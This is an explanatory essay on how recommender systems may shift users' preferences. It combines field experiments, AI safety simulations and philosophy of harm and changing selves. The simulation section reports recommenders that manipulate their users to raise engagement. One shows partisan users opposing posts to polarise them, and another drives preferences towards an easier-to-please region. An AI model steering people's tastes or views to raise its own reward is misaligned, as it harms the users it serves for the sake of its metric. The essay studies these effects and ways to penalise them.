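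In a newer experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the recommender itself. They found that better recommendation technology increased total viewing and made people rely on recommendations more. Viewing shifted from the biggest hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles, while the most obscure titles hardly gained. This counts against the fear that recommenders push everyone towards the same few hits. But people might watch more moderately popular titles because their tastes have broadened or because they can more easily find films that suit the tastes they already had, and viewing totals would be the same in either case.

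### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed with friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late. For eight days, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips slightly higher for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and stopped doing so for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

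During the campaign, the users with the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall. Overall use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks after the boost ended and then became indistinguishable from the other group's. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Only about 18% of the boosted group had received a clip, compared with 2% of the others.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned something about its users. In their model, a user has a fixed taste θ for some kind of video, and the system has an estimate of it, m₀. If the estimate is too low, the system rarely shows such videos and so gets little evidence that it is wrong. New evidence moves the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

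m₂ = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

Here ω is the weight of the new evidence, between 0 and 1. Changing the feed has a downside, so the system does it only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold. Suppose the true taste is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary use, with ω at 0.1, would move the estimate by 0.04, and the feed would stay the same. A campaign that raised ω to 0.5 would move the estimate by 0.2, enough to change the feed even though the user's taste stayed at 0.6.

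In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group and anime's was 2.5% higher, while the shares for books and cars were lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those already recommended to fans of celebrity videos. People became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category, not especially in the ones that gained most. If the clips had mainly worked as advertising for celebrities, the increase should have been especially large in those categories. The campaign's ranking change did not apply to live streams, and live-stream viewing stayed the same.

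This makes it likely that the system's learning contributed, but the evidence is incomplete. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, much less than games, which is odd if the system had discovered that users wanted more celebrity content than they were getting. Celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously received a moderate amount of them, as the researchers' model predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

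Habit is also hard to rule out. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have made people repeat their old viewing patterns. But someone who gets used to staying up may want different videos at three in the morning, and the recommender would adapt to that too. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform.

The researchers describe the result as better matching between users and videos, and leave open how it affects users' welfare. The platform had launched the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy. A person can have a real and stable taste for watching videos at 3 a.m. and still be worse off when a system gets better at serving that taste.

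### Stable tastes and slow discovery

Economists have long been wary of explaining behaviour by changes in taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that it is more fruitful to assume tastes are stable and similar across people, and to look for changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music gets better at appreciating it, so they enjoy each hour more and listen more often. On this view, Ines has always wanted absorbing evenings, and she has learned through practice to get them from thrillers.

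A related idea is that people have to find out what they like. In the model of Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, a consumer has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. She estimates them from experience, much as a statistician fits a regression line, and a company decides which experiences she gets. The enjoyment she gets from an item is

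u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + ε

where each x records how much of some feature the item has, each β is her true taste for that feature, α is a baseline she knows and ε is chance. She revises her estimates of the βs when an item turns out better or worse than she expected.

Suppose Ines loves a certain actor, who adds 2 points to her enjoyment of any film, and is indifferent to thrillers, which add 0. She has come to believe that each adds 1. She therefore expects a thriller with the actor to be worth 2 points, and apart from chance, it is. Since nothing surprises her, she learns nothing, and she will keep overrating thrillers as long as the service shows her only thrillers with that actor. Seeing one without him would start to correct her belief.

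A company that knew a viewer's mistakes about her own tastes could choose films that preserve them. Della Lena and colleagues show that a company can slow her learning even without knowing those mistakes, by combining items that are already popular and often consumed together. Combinations that break the usual pattern speed up her learning. A recommender can therefore leave people worse off without changing their tastes, by keeping them mistaken about what they like. A training rule that penalised only changes in taste would miss this, and might penalise a surprising film that corrected the mistake.

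The model can't provide evidence that tastes are stable, because it assumes that they are. Della Lena and colleagues note that it reproduces the shifting and inconsistent judgments that psychologists often explain by saying that people construct their preferences as they go. The same behaviour therefore fits both accounts. Stigler and Becker's approach has a similar weakness, because an economist determined to treat tastes as fixed can nearly always attribute a change in choices to some change in skill or knowledge. The disagreement is also partly about what "preference" means. If practice has left Ines disposed to pick thrillers over comedies, her preferences between films have changed, even if her underlying wish for an absorbing evening has not.

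### From choice to welfare

In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) think that the problem goes deeper than missing experiments. Researchers usually describe recommenders as estimating people's preferences and then finding items that satisfy them. They point out that this description also serves as a moral justification, since it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined. They doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

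The experiments above support this criticism to some extent. A rating can reflect the number displayed beside it, a viewing record can reflect what appeared in the top row of the page, and a short-video platform may detect tastes that its users would rather not indulge. A developer could answer that the data only have to be good enough. Zielnicki and colleagues, for example, cite research in which engagement and variety of viewing correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention. This defence is reasonable when films are recommended to people whose tastes are settled, but much weaker when the recommender may have shaped the tastes by which they judge their satisfaction.

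### An experiment that could isolate taste

An experiment could distinguish a change in taste from most other explanations for changed choices by randomly varying what people are shown and later having them choose from a neutral menu. A film service would ask for volunteers and randomly give some of them a front page with many extra thrillers for three months, while others got an ordinary mixture. Everyone would then go a month without recommendations. After that, each person would choose a film to watch from the same dozen unfamiliar titles, shown in random order with posters of equal size, plain descriptions and trailers, and no predicted ratings.

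If the thriller group still chose more thrillers, neither salience nor the system's better knowledge of its users could be the reason, because everyone would have the same menu. The month's break and the new layout would weaken habits of clicking. Learning is harder to rule out, because three months of thrillers also teach people what thrillers are like more fully than any description can. The researchers could therefore give a third group a few varied thrillers, enough for its members to find out whether they like the genre. If the heavily exposed group still chose more thrillers than the third group, simple discovery would be a poor explanation, although Stigler and Becker could still argue that practice explains the difference.

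It would also help to ask people, before they choose, how much they expect to enjoy each film and how sure they are. MovieLens users answered such questions for months, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes such data public. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, making one choice each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in thriller choices from 50% to 55%. That is more people than the whole MovieLens experiment had, but far fewer than the 8.5 million in Netflix's. A second menu six months later would show whether the new taste had lasted.

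## A simulated recommender penalised for changing its users

That experiment would take most of a year, and a company would learn only about a recommender that people had already used. In 2022, Carroll, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a way to estimate before release how a recommender would change people's preferences, and to penalise it during training for changes that look suspicious. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences the programmer knows.

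Two earlier simulations showed why a company might want such a penalty.

### Systems that alter their own data

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, called the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data that the system causes. This can happen without anyone's tastes changing. If viewers with mixed tastes, like Ines, cancel their subscriptions, the service's predictions improve because the users who were hard to predict have left.

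Krueger and colleagues found that an obvious safeguard, making the system short-sighted by scoring it only on the next reaction, can fail. They built a small game in which a system either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A short-sighted system should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. Then they added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, although each one's own training still rewarded only the current round. Copies that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when compared, so they survived.

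The team then simulated a news service. Showing a type of user an article in the top position always raised that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate faster, and they also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with accuracy above 60%, those with population-based training had changed users more than equally accurate ones with ordinary training. The team programmed the users to change, but the simulation shows that a different training method can increase the change without affecting accuracy.

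Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by moving each copy to a different group of users at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offered a test for whether a recommender is exploiting its influence. The test compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations cannot affect preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things, the real one is exploiting what they call user tampering. A service that shows Ines thrillers because she finishes them passes, even if her taste narrows, but a service fails if its reason for showing her thrillers she finds dull is that she will love them by spring.

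Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. One of the five users has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. When partisan users see a post from the other side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is a simplified version of a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan.

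The system learned a three-stage plan. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked far more often. For right-wing users, it followed the same plan with left and right swapped. The centrist, whose preferences the posts could not change, got posts that suited their initial preferences.

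Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then used only the one that had done best. It scored about as well as the system they were studying, which they took as a sign that the system could have done well without tampering. The comparison is imperfect, though. As Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge, the crude recommender also polarised its users a little, because about three of its ten random picks came from the opposing side.

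### Preferences as vectors

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time t as a vector u, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature an item can have. Each item is a vector x with the same features. To find what an item is worth to the person, multiply the matching entries and add up the results:

value = u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

Suppose Ines's preferences are 0.6 for suspense and 0.8 for humour. A pure thriller (1 for suspense, 0 for humour) is worth 0.6 to her, and a pure comedy is worth 0.8.

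The simulation has two features and every vector has length one, so a preference is a direction on a circle. Users usually choose items they value, and the researchers made some preferences lead to more consistent choices than others. Consistency peaks at 80 degrees and 270 degrees. If half the items on a page are worth 1 to a user and half are worth 0, users at 80 degrees pick a better item 73% of the time, and users at 270 degrees do so 98% of the time. Users began with preferences around 130 degrees. They would be much easier to please if the system could move them to 270 degrees, which gives it the incentive Russell had described in his book.

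The simulated users' tastes change by a rule adapted from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues. At each step, a user shifts towards preferences that would make the next page more enjoyable, but gives 90% of the weight to how that page looks by present preferences. Users also overestimate how much of the next page will be whatever is already common, so after a page with 60% thrillers and 40% comedies, they expect about 77% thrillers. If Ines worked like this, a page full of thrillers would gradually give her a taste for them, because liking thrillers would make her evenings better.

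### Predicting where preferences will go

A real company sees only what was on each page and what the user picked, not the vectors or the rule by which they change. The researchers therefore trained a model on that information alone, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. At every step the model estimates the user's current preferences, which imply a probability for each item on the page. The model is trained to make the user's actual choice likely.

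To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it fill a page with recommendations, have the model simulate the user's choice, add the page and the choice to the user's history, and repeat. The average of many runs shows how preferences would probably change.

The model predicted the next step nearly as well as anyone could who knew the rule of taste change. But the researchers had to tell it how preferences lead to choices. They argue that the problem is nearly hopeless without some such assumption, a view consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring preferences from behaviour. Moderate errors in the assumption did little damage, but larger ones did more.

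### The penalty

The next step is to compare the predicted changes with a course of change that the designers trust, which Carroll and colleagues call a safe shift. Their measure of the distance between the two is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences by then, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had on the safe course, and E is an average over chance. The formula adds up how much more each chosen item is worth under the user's actual preferences than under the ones they would have had. If Ines's preferences move from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.96, 0.28), and the safe course would have left them unchanged, every thriller she then watches adds 0.36.

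The researchers use two baselines for how a user's preferences could safely develop. One is the user's initial preferences, a baseline they call "very crude", since people's tastes change anyway. The other is the preferences the user would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. Ideally, they would compare Ines with a version of herself who could look through everything on offer and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random recommendations instead, where at least no system has chosen what she sees.

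Training then maximises engagement minus a weighted penalty for each distance:

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ] − ν₁D(initial) − ν₂D(random)

Both distances contain the engagement term, so the expression reduces to a weighted sum of three scores: how well the chosen items match the user's new preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences a random feed would have produced. The researchers weighted the three equally, so a film recommended to Ines scores highest when it suits all three sets of preferences.

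### What the penalty achieved

The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated runs, with the true rule of taste change available in training and testing.

| Recommender | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
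| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It scored highest of the four systems on engagement. But the items it led users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences, and even lower value when judged by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

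The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The distance from their initial preferences was 3.72 (5.71 minus 1.99), compared with 7.57 for the long-horizon system. Removing the reward for influencing users therefore cut the shift by about half, and the rest was a side effect.

With the penalty, the long-horizon system stayed much closer to both baselines, but its engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a film company might consider it large. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that even random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by only 16%, although the two studies measure engagement differently.

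The penalised system's figures also show a fault in the formula. People's choices were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their preferences at the time, which makes the "distance" −0.93. Because this measure can be negative, unlike a real distance, the system can earn points by serving tastes people no longer have. This is a mild form of lock-in, which means holding people to the preferences they had when the system learned them.

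The formula can also miss a change because it counts only the items people choose. Suppose Ines watches only thrillers and likes them as much as before, but has lost all interest in documentaries. Each thriller has the same value under her old and new preferences, so the distance is zero.

The totals are weaker evidence than they appear. The penalised systems were trained on that total, so a high figure shows that the training worked but not whether the total measures anything people should care about. The case that the shifts were bad when there was no penalty rests mostly on the researchers' reading of the graphs. They called the crowding of users into one region "potentially concerning" and asked what would follow if the scale were political.

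A company would have to use the learned model in place of the true rule. When the researchers trained the long-horizon systems this way, the penalised one still scored far higher on the true totals, at 15.52 against 3.36. But the model underestimated how far the unpenalised long-horizon system in the table was from the random-feed baseline, putting the distance at 3.53 when the true figure was 8.58. It still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, so it is good enough for choosing between two recommenders, but it would be risky to use for enforcing a fixed limit on how far a system may move people.

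### Which rule of taste change?

The three simulations use contradictory rules for how users' preferences change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user becomes more interested in right-wing articles in Krueger and colleagues' news service, but more interested in left-wing ones in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users' preferences drift towards whatever they expect to see most. A penalty based on the wrong rule could discourage harmless recommendations and let harmful ones through.

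Psychological research does not settle which rule is right. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds rival models from several known effects. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The paper cites research in which each extra exposure raised liking by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Another is hedonic adaptation, in which the pleasure of something new wears off. If hedonic adaptation dominated, a long-horizon system might do best to give Ines more variety.

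People may also resist such changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who cut back on a service to limit the drift in their own opinions, whereas Carroll and colleagues' simulated users had to pick something from every page and could not leave.

The best answer to these objections is that Carroll and colleagues' method learns from data how users' preferences change, rather than relying on a programmer's guess. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical analysis, describes this as one of two broad approaches; the other is to take a ready-made model from earlier research. Learning from data is an advantage over the earlier simulations, but the researchers tested their method with only one true rule of preference change, and on convenient data. Half of the histories came from a recommender that showed an even mixture of everything 80%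 of the time, which is very close to the random baseline the model later had to predict. They also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real service will be like that.

### Natural changes and good changes

Even a perfect forecast of how users' preferences would develop under a random feed would not show that this development is good. In the simulation, the random feed also shifted users' preferences, but towards a different region from the one the trained systems favoured. On a real service, a random feed would reflect the catalogue, so if the company had bought mostly thrillers, a user's "natural" preferences would be those that develop when most of what they are shown is thrillers.

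In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a related rule that limits how much and how fast a person's preferences change, relative to a baseline that depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's existing course already involves harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. Under that baseline, if a gambler would have kept craving bets without the system, a recommender that helped the craving fade would appear to cause a deviation. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the baseline and the limits, and they have not tested the framework on users.

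The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal, most of whom did not know or particularly like electronic music. On weekdays for four weeks, participants listened to a selection of electronic music with either high or low variety. Questionnaires before, during and four weeks after the listening period suggested that varied recommendations made people more open to the genre and weakened some of their stereotypes about it. Every participant heard electronic music, so part of the change could have come from being in a study about it. If the recommendations did cause the change, few people would call it a harm, but a penalty measured from the listeners' initial preferences would still count it as a deviation.

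Krueger and colleagues had anticipated this problem in a footnote. They wrote that giving a system no reward for changing people is different from rewarding it for keeping people the same. They often preferred the first approach, because nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

Carroll and colleagues reply that they never meant to define harm. Their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, and a large distance is a reason to investigate. They accept that a cautious rule will sometimes penalise a safe recommender. This is a good defence of the forecast as a check before release, when someone can look at a flagged change and decide that it is fine. It works less well for the penalty in training, where the system loses points for every deviation and learns to avoid it. No one can review a change that training has prevented, such as Ines's new enthusiasm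 for electronic music, and decide that it would have been fine.

### Evidence from real services

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the penalty on real users. The main obstacle is the baseline, which would require giving some users a random feed for months, and companies have little reason to do that.

The closest public data come from KuaiRand, a set of logs from a video service that inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary recommendations. *When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit of these logs, counts 893,793 random insertions for 26,998 users. Such data can show how people react to videos that no algorithm picked for them. But the random videos appeared alongside the usual recommendations, so the logs cannot show how tastes would develop under a fully random feed. The audit's calibration and test periods also total only 17 days.

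Researchers have had more success in separating a recommender's effect from its users' choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared bots that replayed real users' viewing with bots that followed only the recommendations. The recommendations led to more moderate political videos than the users had chosen, especially for very partisan users. The experiment measured what YouTube was steering people towards at that point, but not how they had acquired their tastes, which years of earlier recommendations may have influenced.

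*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), by a team partly from Meta, avoids the baseline problem by counting the consumption of harmful content as the harm. Its recommender trades clicks against that consumption and accounts for how recommendations change people's interests. A change of interest matters only if it leads people to more harmful content. This is easier to measure, though someone still has to decide which content is harmful. The tests used partly simulated film data.

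Real data would also raise a difficulty that does not show up in the simulation: the model may record a passing mood, like the one from Ines's hard winter, as a change in her preferences, and the penalty would then apply to it. Carroll and colleagues admit that their vector u captures whatever drives a person's choices at the moment and is poorly suited to long-term preferences.

A company with a good model of how tastes change could also use it to change them on purpose. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies algorithms that choose recommendations to shift the preferences of a whole population. These algorithms use the same kind of feedback between recommendation and taste that Carroll and colleagues wanted to restrain.

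## Parfit's Russian nobleman: better or worse off by which preferences

Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon system performed well when judged by the preferences it had produced in its simulated users, but badly when judged by the ones they started with. To say whether it left them worse off, we need to know which preferences to judge by. Philosophers' best-known example of this problem is Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman and his land.

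### The nobleman's promise

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who is asking as only a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

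Normally someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told you to keep from him is an exception, because addiction clouds his judgement. The nobleman's judgement is clear, but Parfit suggests that his wife could still refuse, because she made her promise to an earlier self who no longer exists and so can't release her. On Parfit's view, staying the same person consists of links such as memory, intention and character, which can weaken over time. He compares talk of successive selves to dividing Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union, and doesn't mean that the wife has literally had two husbands.

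In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) turned this idea against Parfit. If the older man is too separate from the younger one to cancel the promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Twenty years will also have changed the wife, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. By the same logic, she may be a widow. Beck's objection is a good reason not to treat selves as parties to a contract, but it doesn't settle whether losing his ideals left the nobleman worse off. The young man would say he had lost what mattered most to him, while the older man might say he had grown up.

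### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers call the common definition of harm the counterfactual comparative account. In the standard form that Carlson (2018) gives, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Hanna, in *Harm*, specifies the comparison more exactly, as one with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, which means roughly the one that otherwise differs least from ours. If W is a person's welfare and e is the event, then

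harm of e = W(without e) − W(with e)

A positive result is a harm and a negative one is a benefit.

Suppose Ines's film service filled her page with thrillers for months and changed her taste. On the counterfactual account of harm, the recommendations harmed her only if she would have been better off without them. She doesn't have to notice or mind the change. But if a rival service would have given her the same taste, she would have been no better off without the recommendations, so they did not harm her. Some critics think that cases like this, which philosophers call preemption, refute the account, but Hanna defends it against them.

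Even if everyone agreed on what would have happened, we would still need a way to measure W. Suppose W is how well Ines's life suits her preferences. The table gives invented ratings for the year after the change, depending on whether she watches a mixture of films or mostly thrillers.

| | Year of mixed films | Year of thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier preferences | 6 | 1 |
| By her later preferences | 5 | 7 |

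The earlier Ines and the later Ines each prefer their own year. By her earlier preferences, the change did her 5 points of harm (6 − 1). By her later ones, it did her 2 points of good (5 − 7 = −2). The account defines harm as one welfare level minus another, but it doesn't specify which row to use. More data about Ines would not help, because we already have all four numbers.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) uses grids like this one to study such choices. In one example, a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose.

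### Judging by the earlier preferences

The young nobleman would want his own ideals to decide, and some of Parfit's arguments seem to support him. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he had to weigh his future and present values equally, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this is indefensible, because nobody can treat their own ideals as just one set of tastes among others.

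But that argument is about what the young man has reason to do now. By the same argument, at fifty he should act on the values he has then, so his earlier self has no lasting authority. Parfit writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. Few people would say he still had a strong reason to write poems.

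Judging by earlier preferences would also class a lot of education as harmful. A boy who finds novels dull would rate a life full of them poorly, so a teacher who gave him a love of reading would count as having harmed him. One could reply that the boy would have approved if he had known what he was missing. But Bykvist points out that what people would want if fully informed depends on their personalities, so well-informed versions of the earlier and later selves could still disagree.

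Parfit observes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. Ines probably wants to watch a documentary next Friday only if she is still in the mood, and doesn't much mind if she isn't. If so, the 1 in the table overstates her objection to a year of thrillers. The nobleman's ideals are different, since he wants the peasants to have the land whatever he later feels.

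People can also want their preferences to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would give a frivolous life a low rating today, but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Viewing records might show what Ines liked last autumn, but not whether she wanted her tastes to stay the same.

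### Judging by the later preferences

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented without removing any. Under this test, as described in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022), a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given time to reflect, full evidence and freedom from bias.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, writing with Sunstein, objected that this test often fails for what she calls personally transformative experiences, which change what someone values. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a man who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting a child, he comes to love the child, and he is glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the test only because it led him to approve of it. A recommender that changed Ines's tastes could pass in the same way.

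Sincere later approval can still be a poor guide. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish she had had a different one. She can predict this, but it gives her no good reason to conceive now.

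One possible requirement is that a person approve of a preference change both before and after it. Pettigrew considers this requirement for nudges and rejects it. In Ines's case, it would give her earlier self a veto, which brings back the problem with education. Sometimes a person would not approve of any option after choosing it. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives the example of someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single.

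Later selves do sometimes object, and what they object to depends on which preferences we count. Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You will always have more of the drug, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we add up your satisfied desires, the addiction has made your life much better. Yet you didn't want to become an addict, and you will always regret it. Parfit therefore thinks it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about your life as a whole or a large part of it.

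An engagement total resembles the sum of daily desires. It counts each evening on which Ines wants another episode and watches one, but leaves out any regret she has about becoming someone who wants one every evening. Asking for her global preferences would correct this mistake. But a system that can change her taste in films might also be able to change how she feels about her life.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

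Bykvist's own solution is to judge each life by the preferences the person would have while leading it. In Ines's table, this means comparing the 6 in the upper left with the 7 in the lower right, so the change benefits her by 1 point. He argues that how good a life is for you doesn't depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

This gives an answer that doesn't depend on which life the philosopher goes on to live. If we judged by the preferences they ended up with, whichever of Oxford and Sweden they chose would be better for them, which wouldn't help them decide between the two.

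Bykvist also argues against relying on preferences between lives. Suppose a woman in life A rates A at 0 and life B at −2. In life B, she would rate A at 8 and B at 6. She prefers A in both cases. But she would be indifferent to A while living it and would like B while living it, so Bykvist concludes that B is better for her. If he is right, even agreement between the earlier and later selves doesn't settle which life is better.

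Bykvist's method requires us to compare the strength of feelings across different sets of preferences. If we halve the later Ines's ratings, to 2.5 and 3.5, she still prefers thrillers, but the comparison becomes 6 against 3.5 and the change harms her. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say one person loves their partner more than another person does. That shows the comparisons make sense, but a company would also have to measure the feelings accurately.

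Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the same idea to periods within one life, so how good your youth was for you depends on how you felt about it at the time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that this ignores what people feel about other periods of their lives. She concedes that some of these feelings don't matter. A young man who loves grapes may like the idea of eating them in old age, but only because he is imagining eating them now. But if he really doesn't want his older self to own a ring, owning one in old age frustrates that desire, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore it.

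The nobleman's wish for his estates is a desire of this second sort, about what actually happens later. Bykvist accepts that such desires count towards how well a whole life goes, even if they don't affect how well it is going at any particular time. He gives the example of an author who falls into a coma just after finishing her life's work, which is then published. By the same reasoning, giving away the land could make the nobleman's life as a whole go better in one respect, even though he resents it when he is older.

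A harder problem is that a system could make people easier to please. If the service replaced a demanding taste with one its catalogue easily satisfied, Ines might like her new life more than she would have liked the old one, and Bykvist's method would count this as a benefit. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon system did much the same to its simulated users.

Bykvist admits that his theory doesn't deal with creating and satisfying new preferences. He also assumes that all the preferences in his grids are rational, autonomous and authentic. That assumption might exclude tastes that a company has manufactured, but then we would need an account of autonomy to identify them. Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers had hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

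### Weighing all the selves together

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that people facing such decisions should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. One of his examples, Fernando, is modelled on the nobleman. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his future pension to effective charities, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should not automatically follow either his present values or his future ones.

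If Ines's earlier and later preferences have equal weight, the year of mixed films averages 5.5 and the year of thrillers averages 4. The change therefore harms her by 1.5 points, whereas on Bykvist's method it benefits her. If the earlier preferences have weight w and the later ones have the rest, the averages are

mixed films: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

thrillers: 1w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 6w

The change is a harm whenever w is more than 2/7, or about 29%. Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to choosing the weights, including how much past selves should count and whether distant future selves should count less. He offers the average as a guide to making decisions, so using it to define harm goes beyond what he proposes.

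Parfit had already pointed out that giving a person's present and future values equal weight would require the young nobleman to give weight to values he finds contemptible, simply because he will hold them one day. He might do so out of modesty, since his present values could be mistaken. But then he should also listen to other well-informed people, who are just as likely to be right as his future self. A defender of averaging could answer that the question is what is good for one person, so only that person's selves should count. This is a good answer for disagreements about films, but it is less convincing for ideals, because the nobleman's younger and older selves disagree about what is owed to the peasants, not just about what suits him.

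Paul also objects that people may not know the numbers they are supposed to average. Some experiences can't be grasped by anyone who hasn't had them, and she argues that someone without children can't know how much they would value being a parent. Pettigrew learned from friends and colleagues how parenthood can change people's values. The objection matters less here, because a film service has records of far more people and Ines already knows what a thriller is like. Still, other people's experience shows only how people react on average, and Ines may react differently.

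Averaging can also reward a system for spoiling what people used to enjoy. Suppose the service makes Ines dislike her old films, so that her later rating for the mixed year falls from 5 to 1. With equal weights, the mixed year now averages 3.5, and the thriller year still averages 4. The change now counts as a benefit, although she enjoys thrillers no more than before. Bykvist's method avoids this mistake because it leaves out the later Ines's rating of a year she didn't have.

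### Welfare that does not depend on preferences

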